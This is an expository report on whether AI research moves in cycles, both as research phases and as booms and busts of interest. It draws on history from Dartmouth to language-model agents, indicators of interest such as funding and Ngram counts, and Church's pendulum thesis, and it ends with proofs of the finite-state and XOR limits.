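# Cycles in machine learning: research phases, returns to theory, and booms and busts of interest

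## Two claims about cycles in artificial intelligence

Researchers, historians and investors often say that artificial intelligence moves in cycles, but they mean two different things. Some mean that research goes through phases. Researchers mostly invent components for some years, then mostly combine known components into large systems, then turn to theory that explains what the systems do. Others mean that outside interest rises and collapses. Money and attention surge, then fall in an "AI winter" (a period of sharply reduced funding and interest), and surge again some years later. This report calls the first idea the research claim and the second the interest claim.

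### The field and its methods

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do things that require intelligence in people. The name dates from 1955, when a few researchers sought funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. That conjecture does not commit anyone to a particular technique, and the techniques called AI have changed several times. In his 2023 lecture *Artificial Intelligence*, the historian Thomas Haigh therefore treats AI as a brand. Whether a project carried the label, he argues, depended more on its people, institutions and funders than on its technical content. For example, he writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that the US defence research agency ARPA classed its 1970s speech-recognition programme as AI,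 while IBM did not use the label for its own work on the same problem.

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program's behaviour comes from data instead of being written out by a programmer. For example, IBM's speech group used a computer to estimate how likely each word was to follow another, rather than trying to write down the grammar of English. The estimates came from a large body of text, including 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed while fighting antitrust cases. The group's speech recogniser then used these probabilities to guess what a speaker had said.

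Symbolic AI manipulates symbols using explicit rules that people write. A symbol might stand for a block on a table or a strain of bacteria, and the program searches for a chain of rules that leads from the known facts to an answer. This approach dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s. Its best-known commercial product was the expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists to a narrow task. XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into manufacturing plans, began with 480 such rules. Anyone can read the rules and trace a conclusion back through them, but people have to write and maintain each rule.

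A neural network is a model made of connected units, and training uses data to adjust the strengths of the connections, called "weights". Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s took an image from a 400-pixel camera, passed it through 512 adjustable weights and produced eight outputs. Training adjusted the weights so that the outputs fitted the sample images better. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns. Extra layers remove that limit but make it hard to tell which weights caused an error. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented in the journal *Nature* in 1986, solves this problem by calculating how much each weight contributed to the error, working backwards from the output layer by layer. What the network has learned is spread across its weights,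 so people can't read it the way they would read a rule.

The Dartmouth workshop met in 1956, and through the 1960s military money supported symbolic AI at a handful of American universities. In 1973, James Lighthill wrote a critical report on the field in Britain. Expert systems boomed commercially in the early 1980s and collapsed at the end of the decade. Probabilistic methods spread during the 1990s. In 2012, a neural network named AlexNet won an image-recognition contest, which set off a new rush of investment. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Investment reached a record in 2025. By December 2026 the boom was well into its second decade, though AI shares had fallen sharply that autumn.

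### How the two claims come apart

The interest claim is the more familiar. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), Haigh remarks that people usually tell the story of AI as a series of enthusiasms, each ending in bitter disappointment. Neither claim implies the other, though it is easy to infer the research claim from the interest claim. A field that falls out of favour sometimes changes what it does, but not always.

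Researchers working with backpropagation went from a building block (a reusable method from which many systems can be made) to system building (combining known components, data and computing power into a working whole) while interest in AI was falling. The *Nature* article on backpropagation came out in 1986, when attendance at AI conferences peaked. Attendance then dropped until about 1999. During that slump, Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, at first with samples from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 the technology went into commercial machines that read cheques. With expert systems, by contrast, interest collapsed but much of the work did not change. Companies stopped buying them under that name, yet programmers in the 1990s kept automating procedures with coded rules and called it "business logic".

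The two can still affect each other. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator compares the expert-systems boom with the present one and argues that busts change research funding and research trends as well as commercial investment. Haigh similarly describes how, in the 1990s, loss of faith in symbolic methods made room for insect-like robots, genetic algorithms and probabilistic reasoning. But this causal link needs evidence in each case, because falling investment does not establish that researchers turned to theory, nor does a burst of theory papers signal a coming winter.

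### What counts as a cycle

A cycle in the strict sense is a rise and fall that repeats because each phase helps cause the next. Casual discussions of AI cycles usually mention only the repetition, not how one phase leads to the next.

In *Working Plans*, the opening chapter of their study of business cycles, Burns and Mitchell (1946) described expansions followed by contractions and then by revivals that merge into the next expansion. They called this sequence "recurrent but not periodic", meaning that it repeats, but not at fixed intervals. According to *The Nature and Causes of Business Cycles* (Burns, 1969), American business cycles between 1854 and 1961 averaged 49 months but ranged from 17 to 101. Uneven gaps between AI booms are therefore no objection to the claim that interest in AI moves in cycles.

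Burns and Mitchell deliberately left causes out of their definition, because an observer cannot tell at the start whether a movement comes from inside the economy or outside it. They could do this because they had many cycles to compare. An average of 49 months over that period implies some two dozen American cycles. AI has had only a few booms, so repetition is much weaker evidence of a cycle, and the argument depends more on identifying the mechanism.

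The usual explanation for these cycles is overpromising. In *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, Cummins quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who blamed past winters on people who "claimed things they couldn't deliver". That is a decent explanation of why booms end, but a cycle also needs an explanation of why they start again. One could argue that winters make room for the ideas behind the next boom, as the 1990s perhaps did for neural networks. But IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* credits cheap computers with giving neural-network researchers the power to run many layers. If cheap hardware was the main cause of the later boom, and hardware would have become cheap with or without an AI winter, then the later boom followed the earlier one but did not result from it.

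Other patterns can look like cycles on a chart, such as a long upward trend with setbacks. Total corporate investment in AI, as counted by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), fell 44% from $361 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023, then rose to $582 billion in 2025. The data through 2023 looked like a bust. But growth alone does not rule out a cycle. Burns points out that a business cycle almost always includes some growth, with each peak usually higher than the one before. The difference is whether the rise itself caused the fall, and annual totals are not enough to determine that.

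A bubble can rise and burst just once, as the market for expert-system software did, whatever happened later to AI as a whole. Fashions can also change without ever changing back. In business computing, the "electronic data processing" of the 1950s gave way to "management information systems" and then to "knowledge management". Haigh, who traces that succession in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), finds AI remarkable because an old name came back, attached to new technology. The return of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the 2020s did not mean a return to symbolic AI.

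### What maturity can mean

People who expect machine learning to turn towards theory often add that the field is maturing. A field is mature to the degree that it has shared problems, textbooks, stable methods and theory that guides practice, and it can develop some of these before others.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn treated having a paradigm as the mark of a mature science. By a paradigm he meant an achievement that a whole community accepts as the model for further work. Students of light had no such model before Newton. Rival schools explained light as particles, as a change in the medium between object and eye, or as something involving an emanation from the eye, and each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. The study of electricity was in much the same state in the early eighteenth century, until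 work by Benjamin Franklin and others gave researchers common ground. Kuhn considered the members of these schools scientists but thought their combined output was something less than science.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a science that is mature in this sense alternates between "normal" periods, when researchers solve puzzles within the paradigm, and revolutions that replace the paradigm. So "the field is maturing" could mean that upheaval is nearly over, or that this alternation is about to begin.

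AI acquired two signs of a mature field, established courses and a consensus, well before it had a third, methods that worked outside the classroom. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) traces the subject through the model curricula of the ACM, the main American computing society. In 1968 AI was an advanced elective that the society called "essentially descriptive". By 1991 AI and robotics formed one of ten areas that every computer science student should cover. Textbooks had also appeared, and they agreed with one another partly because they left out competing approaches. Elaine Rich, for example, dismissed neural networks in two sentences of her 1983 textbook. Yet Haigh, who studied AI in the early 1990s, later judged that the search techniques taught in those courses would have failed on problems of realistic size.

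### Indicators of interest and what each misses

Nobody can measure interest in AI directly, so the argument depends on proxies. The traditional proxy is grant funding, which insiders' histories of AI use heavily. But early public money went to very few places. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, so a cut in that spending could hurt the field's most famous researchers without affecting hundreds of others.

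Private investment is a broader measure, but it is just as concentrated in large deals. Stanford HAI counts 28 private AI investments of more than $1 billion in 2025, up from 15 the year before. OpenAI's $40 billion round alone was more than a tenth of the 2025 total of $345 billion, so one deal can change the trend. The figures also exclude state money, including an estimated $184 billion that Chinese government funds put into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

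Society membership figures include ordinary researchers and enthusiasts whom grant totals miss. Haigh uses the membership figures of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group for AI, to question whether there was an AI winter in the 1970s at all. However, membership costs little, and the figures cannot show whether members had money to do research. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which AI researchers founded in 1979, also eventually took over from SIGART as the centre of the community, so a later fall in SIGART's membership might mean only that members had moved.

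Conference attendance has the same problem. Two general meetings once dominated AI, but by the early 2010s the community had spread across about a dozen, and many neural-network specialists preferred their own conference, which began in 1987. A count has to include all of these, or the spread of researchers across conferences will look like a decline. Online meetings have since made the numbers even less reliable. The research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tracks 16 conferences and advises caution, because organisers struggle to measure virtual attendance and remote access draws in people who would never have travelled.

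Course enrolment responds slowly to changes in interest in AI. Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped AI courses during the winter that began in the late 1980s, so someone watching enrolment alone might have missed it. Enrolment in AI courses can also rise just because computer science is growing. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 a decade later, and almost any course in the subject would have filled up. The share of computer science students who take AI is therefore a better measure of interest than the number who do.

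Share prices move fastest and have the narrowest base. They reflect what investors expect a few listed companies to earn, not what research a laboratory can get funded. In July 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia became the first public company worth $4 trillion, while OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known AI developers, were still raising money privately.

Word frequency in Google's Ngram Viewer, which searches a large collection of scanned books, is the easiest indicator to produce and probably the easiest to misread. If a two-word phrase occurs *c* times in a given year's books, and those books contain *N* two-word sequences in all, the chart plots *c*/*N*. The line for "artificial intelligence" can therefore fall in a year when the phrase appears more often, if *N* grows faster. Google states that the collection excludes serials, so it omits the magazines and journals where news of a boom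 would appear first. The viewer also smooths its curves. At a setting of 3, each point averages seven years, which is enough to make a crash look gradual.

The books are an odd sample. *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) compared word use across decades and found that scientific writing took up a growing part of the collection through the twentieth century. That alone would make a technical phrase more common in the collection without any change in public interest. The collection has roughly one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts no more than a little-read monograph. The paper also cites work on the emotional content of books, which suggests that events take roughly a decade to affect it. An Ngram curve may be good evidence that talk of AI rose and fell, but it is poor evidence of when this happened.

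Labels are a problem for nearly all of these measures. At a 1984 conference panel, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which AI funding dried up and everybody hurriedly renamed their projects. Much of that happened, and neural-network research developed largely under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", so a count of AI grants, members or mentions in the 1990s leaves much of it out. Most of the familiar series are also American or British, whereas in South Korea AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

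## Building blocks, systems and theory as phases of research

The claim about research is that it moves in a loop. Someone invents a new building block, such as backpropagation. Researchers and engineers combine it with data, computing power and other known parts to make systems that work. Nobody fully understands why they work, so theorists try to explain them, and the explanations suggest new building blocks. If each step helps bring about the next, this is a cycle in the strict sense.

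The full loop combines remarks by several researchers, each of whom describes part of it. In *Deep Learning for AI*, their lecture as winners of the 2018 Turing Award, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe the step from building blocks to systems, in which free software made it easy to train complicated networks and to reuse the parts of the latest models. In *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, Mitchell (2026) describes the step from systems to theory. He recalls that in the early 1980s people were building many kinds of learning programs with no theory to explain such things as how many examples a program needed. Leslie Valiant published such a theory in 1984. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich describes the step from theory back to building blocks. In *Machine Learning*, a podcast series on the field's history, he told Mitchell about a time when theory led practice, which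 he considered an exception.

Other histories of the field follow different patterns. In a survey of machine learning, Michèle Sebag describes emphasis moving from logical to statistical induction, then to optimisation, and from the search for hypotheses to the search for representations, with no return to an earlier stage. Nello Cristianini uses Kuhn's concepts to treat the rise of data-driven AI as a single paradigm shift. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes a return, but his periods are ages of research and ages of scaling, with no separate phase for theory.

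The loop's first step, from building blocks to systems, is almost true by definition, since nobody can build a system from components that do not exist yet. Examples of it are therefore weak evidence for the view. The view is informative only if theory usually follows systems, that theory yields the next components, and most of the field is in the same phase at the same time.

### Langley's editorials

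The journal *Machine Learning* began publication in 1986, and Pat Langley's editorials for it show what one of its editors wanted the field to be. In *On Machine Learning*, Langley (1986) expected most papers to describe a running system that improved over time. "Yet another program" would not be enough, because the system also had to reveal principles that applied beyond it. He called machine learning largely an empirical science, and he encouraged theory especially where researchers had already studied the tasks and methods by experiment. Like the phase view, this puts systems before theory, but Langley was advising people who were writing for the same journal at the same time.

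Research in the field Langley described used symbols more than numbers. Of the four papers in the first issue, one surveyed decision trees, which classify an example by testing its features in sequence. The others covered learning from a single example by analysing it, a program that modelled early chemists' discoveries, and a general architecture for problem solving. Backpropagation appeared in *Nature* that year, outside this community.

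Two years later, in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, Langley (1988) pressed for more testing of how well programs performed. Dietterich recalls that around 1980 researchers believed each learning problem had a right answer, usually a logical formula, and thought a program had failed if it found a different formula that fitted the data equally well. They had no settled practice of keeping back a test set, meaning examples that the program does not see during training. Dietterich credits Langley with seeing particularly clearly that they needed one. Dietterich compared decision trees with NETtalk, a neural network that learned to pronounce English, and found the network slightly better. By 1998, he says, people like him were basically becoming statisticians, and that year he published a paper on which statistical tests to use in such comparisons.

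Comparing methods on the same task also made the rival schools look more alike. Langley (1989) argued in *Unifying Themes in Empirical and Explanation-Based Learning* that researchers exaggerated the gap between learning from many examples and learning by analysing one. They did so partly through rhetoric and partly by using notations and performance measures that hid what the methods shared. ML Anthology lists his editorial of the same year as *Toward a Unified Science of Machine Learning*, a title with the same theme.

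Langley (1997), in the invited talk *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems*, had mixed feelings about the result but welcomed the wider range of methods. In 1986 most of the community had recognised only a few, mainly those that learned logical rules or decision trees. Ten years later it also accepted neural networks, methods that store examples and generalise only when given a new case, and methods that learn probabilities. Langley described a field with strong experimental, theoretical and applied branches, each with its own criteria for success, which suggests that all three kinds of work were going on together.

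He thought the field had lost AI's original aim of a complete agent that perceives, plans, acts and communicates. Fifteen years earlier, researchers had done considerable work on learning for language, planning and perception. Now most people who called themselves machine-learning researchers were improving the accuracy of simple classifiers or working on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from delayed rewards. Specialists in language and vision had taken over learning in their own areas, and they too were dividing their problems into simple classifications, such as choosing which sense of a word a sentence uses.

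Langley gave three reasons for the narrowing. A public repository of data sets had made experiments with classifiers very easy, companies wanted data mining, and the mathematics of one family of reinforcement-learning methods was elegant enough to attract followers. Causes outside the cycle of research phases therefore contributed a good deal to the change, since the free data and commercial demand did not come from an earlier phase. Langley returned to the subject in *The changing science of machine learning* (2011), an editorial published in the same journal 25 years after his first.

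### From backpropagation to the cheque reader

It took about ten years to turn backpropagation into a machine that banks would buy. Most of the work happened at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory. The network had to learn from examples the many ways people write each of the ten digits.

Yann LeCun, who worked there, developed the convolutional network for problems of this kind. The network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, so once it learns to detect a vertical stroke in one corner, it can detect one anywhere. It also has far fewer weights to train than a network with separate weights for each position.

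Cheques were harder to read than single digits because the digits in a handwritten amount often touch, so the machine has to determine where to cut the image as well as what each piece shows. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that the cheque system went far beyond backpropagation and relied on graph transformer networks. These compare different ways of cutting and reading the string, and they let engineers train the parts of the system together. (They are unrelated to the transformer of 2017.) Bell Labs also worked on special chips for neural networks. After successful field trials, NCR built the technology into its cheque-reading machines in 1996.

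This sequence fits the phase view well, because a general method came first and a decade of engineering followed. Dietterich remembers the Bell Labs work as exciting partly because it dealt with real applications when almost everybody else in machine learning was working on toy problems. But researchers also invented two new building blocks, the convolutional network and the graph transformer network, during what should have been a system-building phase, because the parts they had were not good enough for the job.

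### Support vector machines, where theory came first

The same laboratory also produced the best-known case of theory leading practice. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes of examples. Suppose each example is a list of numbers *x*ᵢ with a label *y*ᵢ of +1 or −1. The method gives an example the score *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* and predicts its class from the sign of the score. Training looks for the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

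½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σᵢ max(0, 1 − *y*ᵢ*f*(*x*ᵢ)).

Each term in the sum is zero if the example lies on the correct side of the boundary and far enough from it. Otherwise, the term grows steadily as the example moves further in the wrong direction. Keeping ‖*w*‖² small makes the gap between the classes wide, and the number *C* sets how much a wide gap matters compared with errors on individual examples.

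The whole expression is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Standard optimisation software could therefore solve it, whereas backpropagation is not guaranteed to avoid false minima. According to Dietterich, people used off-the-shelf software for about a year before computer scientists wrote much faster programs for this problem.

As described so far, the method draws only straight boundaries. It can be extended to curved ones because the solution depends on the examples only through the dot products of pairs, *x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ. Replacing each product with a "kernel" function *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) has the same effect as first moving the examples into a space with many more dimensions. A flat boundary in that space can be curved in the original one.

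The theory behind the SVM was much older than the method. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had developed a general theory of learning in the Soviet Union in the 1960s and 1970s, but few people in the West read it. Vapnik later moved to Bell Labs, where Dietterich recalls that Isabelle Guyon and others were studying Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook on pattern classification almost like the Bible. He thinks the SVM came out of contact between them and Vapnik. Other relevant ideas were available at Wisconsin, where Grace Wahba had been working on kernels in statistics and Olvi Mangasarian had been recasting classification as a mathematical optimisation problem.

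So the theory came before backpropagation, and it led to a new building block in the early 1990s, when the cheque reader was still some years from the market. One laboratory was using theory to invent new methods and building systems at the same time. The phase view fits better if the history starts earlier. The Soviet theory also covered perceptrons, the single-layer networks of the 1950s, so a building block could be said to have led to theory, which led to another building block. That is a fair reading, but the loop then takes more than thirty years and runs through two countries whose researchers hardly read each other's work. With delays that long, the phase view is little help in predicting what the field will do next.

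Dietterich first calls the SVM probably the only time in the history of machine learning when theory led the way, but he later adds boosting. In his MIT thesis, Robert Schapire wanted to prove that anyone with a "weak" learner, which does slightly better than chance, can turn it into one as accurate as they like. His proof combined many weak learners, and it became a practical method. Its inventors tested it on 26 data sets and found it much better than a single decision tree.

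Then practice got ahead of theory again. The original explanation of boosting was that it fits the training data very efficiently, but the statistician Leo Breiman showed that accuracy on new data kept improving even after the fit was perfect, so that explanation had to be wrong. Researchers revised theory, methods and experiments in light of one another within a few years, which is much too quick for each step to count as a phase.

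### Computing systems and the 2010s

Around 2000, which Dietterich remembers as a peak, the exciting methods were SVMs, reinforcement learning and ensembles such as boosting, which combine many models. Neural networks were marginal. According to the phase view, the theory of that period should have produced the next building blocks. AlexNet came next, and almost halved the error rate in the 2012 contest. Bengio and colleagues credit it with a few novelties, such as a simpler kind of unit and a way to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. Otherwise it was the type of convolutional network that LeCun's group had been developing for many years.

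Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Tesla, argues that LeCun in 1989 would have recognised AlexNet's design and training method, so most of the credit belongs to people who were not inventing learning methods. They made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and developed the graphics chips and the software for programming them. They built Google Image Search, which supplied the first rough labels for the training pictures, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where paid workers cleaned up the labels. Karpathy calls AlexNet itself the "final assembly" and compares the many small improvements behind it to dark matter. He asks whether progress in other fields often takes this form too, and suspects that it does.

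Jeff Dean, who led Google's research division, makes the same argument from his own experience. As a student in 1990, he wrote a thesis on training one neural network with 64 processors, convinced that this would be enough for more interesting problems. Dean (2022) says in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that neural networks needed about a million times more computing power than 1990 machines had, and that such computers began to appear in about 2008.

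His golden decade, from about 2011, is mainly a decade of computing systems. Neural networks use only a few kinds of operation, mostly multiplying tables of numbers, and they work even at low precision. Graphics chips could already do such calculations fast. In 2008 one group reported that graphics chips ran some learning methods up to 72.6 times as fast as ordinary processors. Google then designed its own chips, which use lower precision to fit more multiplication circuits into the same area. Its researchers also wrote software that spread the training of one network over many computers. They used it to train a network a hundred times larger than earlier ones on frames from YouTube videos. Some of the network's units learned to respond to faces or cats without labelled examples.

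Backpropagation requires the derivative of the error with respect to every weight. Free programs such as Theano and TensorFlow work these derivatives out automatically, so researchers no longer have to redo the mathematics by hand when they change a network's design. By the time of Dean's essay, people had downloaded TensorFlow more than fifty million times.

Dean helped build several of these systems and might be expected to stress them. But his account agrees with Karpathy's and with the lecture by Bengio and colleagues, who also call graphics chips and large data sets key enablers. This suggests that system building took off when it did because of hardware that other people had developed for video games, not because a phase of theory had ended. The success of the systems then encouraged companies to make better chips, which made larger systems possible, and nothing in this cycle leads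 back to theory.

### From the transformer to agents

The 2010s also produced new building blocks, the most important of which was the transformer of 2017. It uses an operation called attention, in which each position in a text has three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the network multiplies its query *q* with the key *k*ⱼ of every position *j*, and the product measures how well the two match. The network converts these matches into positive weights *a*ⱼ that add up to 1 and computes the weighted sum Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ of the values. When translating a sentence, for example, it can give most of the weight to the words that matter for the next word of the translation, wherever they are in the sentence.

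This calculation does not depend on the order of the inputs, so it also works on other kinds of data. Dean mentions images, video, speech and protein folding. Attention came out of earlier neural networks for translation, and the idea of using one signal to control another is older still.

Dietterich has heard that the transformer's designers arrived at it more or less by trying things out, rather than from theory. This is hearsay, but Bengio and colleagues similarly describe the success of the simpler units in AlexNet as a pleasant surprise that remained mysterious. Dietterich dislikes this way of working. A colleague once told him that he was "searching the space of Turing machines", meaning trying out programs at random. He advises students to study the fundamentals instead, though he concedes that tinkering occasionally works.

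Language models came next, using a training task that needs no human labels. Developers hide words in a text, or cut it off, and train the network to predict what is missing. Because the text itself supplies the answers, the training set can include all available writing. Developers built the large language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals by combining this task with the transformer and a great many chips.

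In 2022 Dean expected the next big system to be a single model for thousands or even millions of tasks, with many components and a learned router to choose which of them to use. In some models of this kind, the router picks only two or three of 2,048 "experts" for each input, which reduces the computation needed. Developers also went on to build compound AI systems, which link one or more models with other software, such as a search engine, a database or a program that checks answers. In one common design, a search program finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input, so the model can use facts it never learned in training.

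The agents of 2025 and 2026 put such a system in a loop. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The model outputs a request for a file, and ordinary software fetches it. The model then generates a change, and the software applies it, runs the tests and returns the results to the model, which generates the next step. This repeats until the tests pass or the loop reaches a limit. The model is usually a transformer, but the tools may be decades old. Work on these agents is plainly system building, and it returns to the complete agent whose disappearance Langley regretted in 1997.

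The idea of such agents is much older than the parts that made them practical. Shakey, a robot that the research institute SRI built in the 1960s, modeled its surroundings from sensor readings, planned and then acted. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, published in 1995, used agents as its unifying theme.

In about 2003 DARPA, the US defence research agency, started a programme to build a personal assistant that learns. The assistant was meant to manage calendars, help with presentations and list what people had agreed to do in meetings. Dietterich, who managed 17 of the subcontracts, thinks the programme cost more than $100 million over five years. The assistants saved everything they saw and filled the computer's disk in about four days. A company that grew out of the project tried to organise people's files and email by task, but users had to keep telling the computer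 what they were working on, and the help they got was not worth the trouble.

Dietterich says that language models have since made many of the programme's goals a reality. This reverses the phase view's order, since people designed the system and spent heavily on it before the building block existed. The failures were part of the research, although someone who holds the phase view could answer that it concerns only systems that work. Dietterich still draws on those failures when he warns that today's agents must fit a person's whole workflow and that someone has to deal with the agents' mistakes.

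Researchers are developing theory while companies are still building agents as fast as they can. Dietterich says machine learning theory is in disarray but starting to catch up, and in 2026 a group of researchers proposed the name "learning mechanics" for a physics-like theory of how neural networks train.

### Phases or separate communities

Many apparent changes of phase may be one research community discovering another. Dietterich did his doctorate in computer science at Stanford while Trevor Hastie and Rob Tibshirani were students in the statistics department, about a hundred metres away, but he never met them. He thinks that even if they had met, none of them would have guessed that their fields were about to converge. When statisticians began attending the main neural-network conference in the early 1990s, he followed some of them around the posters and heard them say they had tried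 something similar in 1962 and never got it to work.

Dietterich describes machine learning from 1980 to 2000 as mostly importing ideas from other fields. The historian Matthew Jones, in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, similarly traces today's emphasis on prediction to parts of applied statistics, AI and database management. If they are right, the turn towards statistics in the 1990s happened because machine-learning researchers started to read the theory that statisticians had been doing all along, not because the field grew out of system building and into theory.

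The phases can be read as describing which kind of work got the most attention, students and prizes, rather than all the work being done. Similarly, a recession is still a recession when some firms expand. On this reading, the phases allow for Vapnik doing theory in the 1960s and Bell Labs working on SVMs and cheque readers at the same time. The rough story then holds up fairly well. Neural networks excited people in the late 1980s, methods with a strong theory did so around 2000, and large systems took over after 2012.

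I think the reply succeeds as a description and fails as an explanation.

AlexNet depended on an older kind of network and on chips made for games. It did not come from the theory that was prominent around 2000, so here one research fashion did not help to cause the next.

Prominence also needs a measure, or anyone can pick the famous events that suit them. Cristianini's approach of analysing the contents of AI's longest-running conference series is more promising than relying on memories, but the result would depend on whether one counts the papers on a topic or their share of all papers. Dean reports that researchers posted more than 32 times as many machine-learning papers to a popular preprint server in 2018 as in 2009. If theory's share of those papers had fallen from 20% to 5%, the field would have seemed to be abandoning theory, even though the number of theory papers had grown more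 than eightfold.

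## The claim that language research alternates every twenty years

Kenneth Church's version of the claim that research moves in cycles is easier to test than most because it gives dates. Church helped to bring statistical methods into language processing at AT&T in the 1980s. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) argues that the field alternates between empiricism and rationalism, changing direction about every twenty years. It assigns empiricism to the 1950s, rationalism to the 1970s and empiricism again to the 1990s. It labels the 2010s, more tentatively, "A Return to Rationalism?"

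Church never formally defines "empiricist" or "rationalist", but his usage is clear enough. Empiricists learn about language from records of what people say and write. In the 1950s they classified words partly by which other words occurred near them, an approach the British linguist J. R. Firth summed up as knowing a word "by the company it keeps". Rationalists start from an explicit grammar or logic and ask whether a method could represent the structure of language even in principle. To make verbs agree with their subjects, a rationalist writes a rule, while an empiricist counts how often "dogs bark" and "dogs barks" occur.

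Church admits that people do not fit neatly into the two camps. John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive who chaired the committee behind the ALPAC report on machine translation, praised both Claude Shannon's information theory and Noam Chomsky, who was rebelling against much of it.

Church attributes the alternation to each generation rebelling against its teachers. Chomsky rebelled against his, and Church's generation rebelled against Chomsky. The winners then stop teaching the losers' arguments, so their students run into the old problems unprepared and reinvent the old answers. Church checked three textbooks and found that none mentioned Pierce. Only one mentioned Minsky and Papert's criticism of the perceptron, and another recommended their book as a description of the method, without telling students that the book is a critique of it. This explanation does imply a cycle, because one school's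 success leaves students ignorant of the other school's arguments, which allows the other school to return.

### Chomsky's objection to finite memory

An *n*-gram model predicts each word from the *n* − 1 words before it. With *n* = 3, a model predicting the word after "the dogs that chased the cat" uses only "the cat", so it will probably rate "barks" above the correct "bark". A larger *n* can fix this sentence, but the same problem returns when more words separate the subject from the verb. In the 1950s many people took a theorem of information theory to mean that *n*-grams capture everything in a text as *n* grows without limit. Chomsky saw that this was little help, since a practical system has to use a small *n*.

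He also objected to a stronger class, finite-state models. A finite-state model has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them as it reads. It can use one state for "singular subject" and another for "plural subject", and so get the verb form right however many words separate the verb from its subject. It fails on centre-embedding, in which a phrase contains another phrase of the same kind with material on both sides. Formally, a grammar has centre-embedding if some category *A* can expand into *xAy*, where neither *x* nor *y* is empty.

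Brackets are the simplest example. A machine with a fixed number of states, *k*, cannot always tell whether brackets balance. Consider the strings made of one opening bracket, two, and so on up to *k* + 1. There are more strings than states, so two of them, with *i* and *j* brackets, must leave the machine in the same state. If *i* closing brackets are then added to each, the first string balances and the second does not, but the machine gives the same answer for both, so it gets one wrong. A machine needs memory that can grow, such as a stack, to get every case right.

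Chomsky argued that English has the same property. His examples include "If S, then S" and "The man who said that S, is arriving today", where S can be any sentence, including another of the same form.

The usual reply is that real texts seldom contain more than two or three levels of embedding, and a finite-state model can handle any fixed number. Church made this reply in his 1980 master's thesis. He later gave Chomsky more credit, because a grammar that allows unlimited embedding is probably simpler than one that stops after two levels. Simplicity is a good reason for a linguist to prefer such a grammar but gives an engineer little reason to use it. Church concedes that attempts to handle rare long-distance cases had usually caused errors in more sentences than they fixed.

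### Why a single-layer perceptron cannot compute XOR

The other objection comes from Minsky and Papert's 1969 book. A perceptron with two inputs and one layer of weights outputs 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* > 0, and 0 otherwise. XOR, or "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. To compute it, the weights must satisfy four inequalities:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | XOR | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
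| 0 | 0 | 0 | *b* ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ + *b* > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ + *b* > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle requirements gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Since *b* is zero or negative, subtracting one *b* cannot make the total smaller, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > 0 as well. This contradicts the last row, so no choice of weights works, and more training data will not help. Geometrically, no straight line separates the two points where XOR is 1 from the two where it is 0.

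Church stresses how many popular methods share this limit. In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the disputed *Federalist* essays by estimating, for each word, how many times more likely James Madison was to use it than Alexander Hamilton. They multiplied these ratios over all the words in an essay. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the method also draws a straight boundary and cannot represent XOR either.

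Church met the problem in comments typed by AT&T's telephone operators. Annotators had labelled some of the comments positive, negative or neutral. Comments with loaded terms such as "Mickey Mouse" were rarely neutral, but they could be positive if the term described a competitor and negative if it described AT&T. A model that gives each word a fixed weight cannot represent this.

A network with one extra layer can compute XOR. One hidden unit switches on when at least one input is 1, another switches on when both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Support vector machines can also compute XOR if they use a suitable kernel, so Church is right to list SVMs among the affected methods only if he means linear ones. In the 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert still held that little of significance had changed since 1969, and that networks with more layers would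 be no better at telling whether a figure is connected. Church quotes a 2006 textbook that called their view "incorrect conjecture", and thinks students lose out when either side dismisses the other like this.

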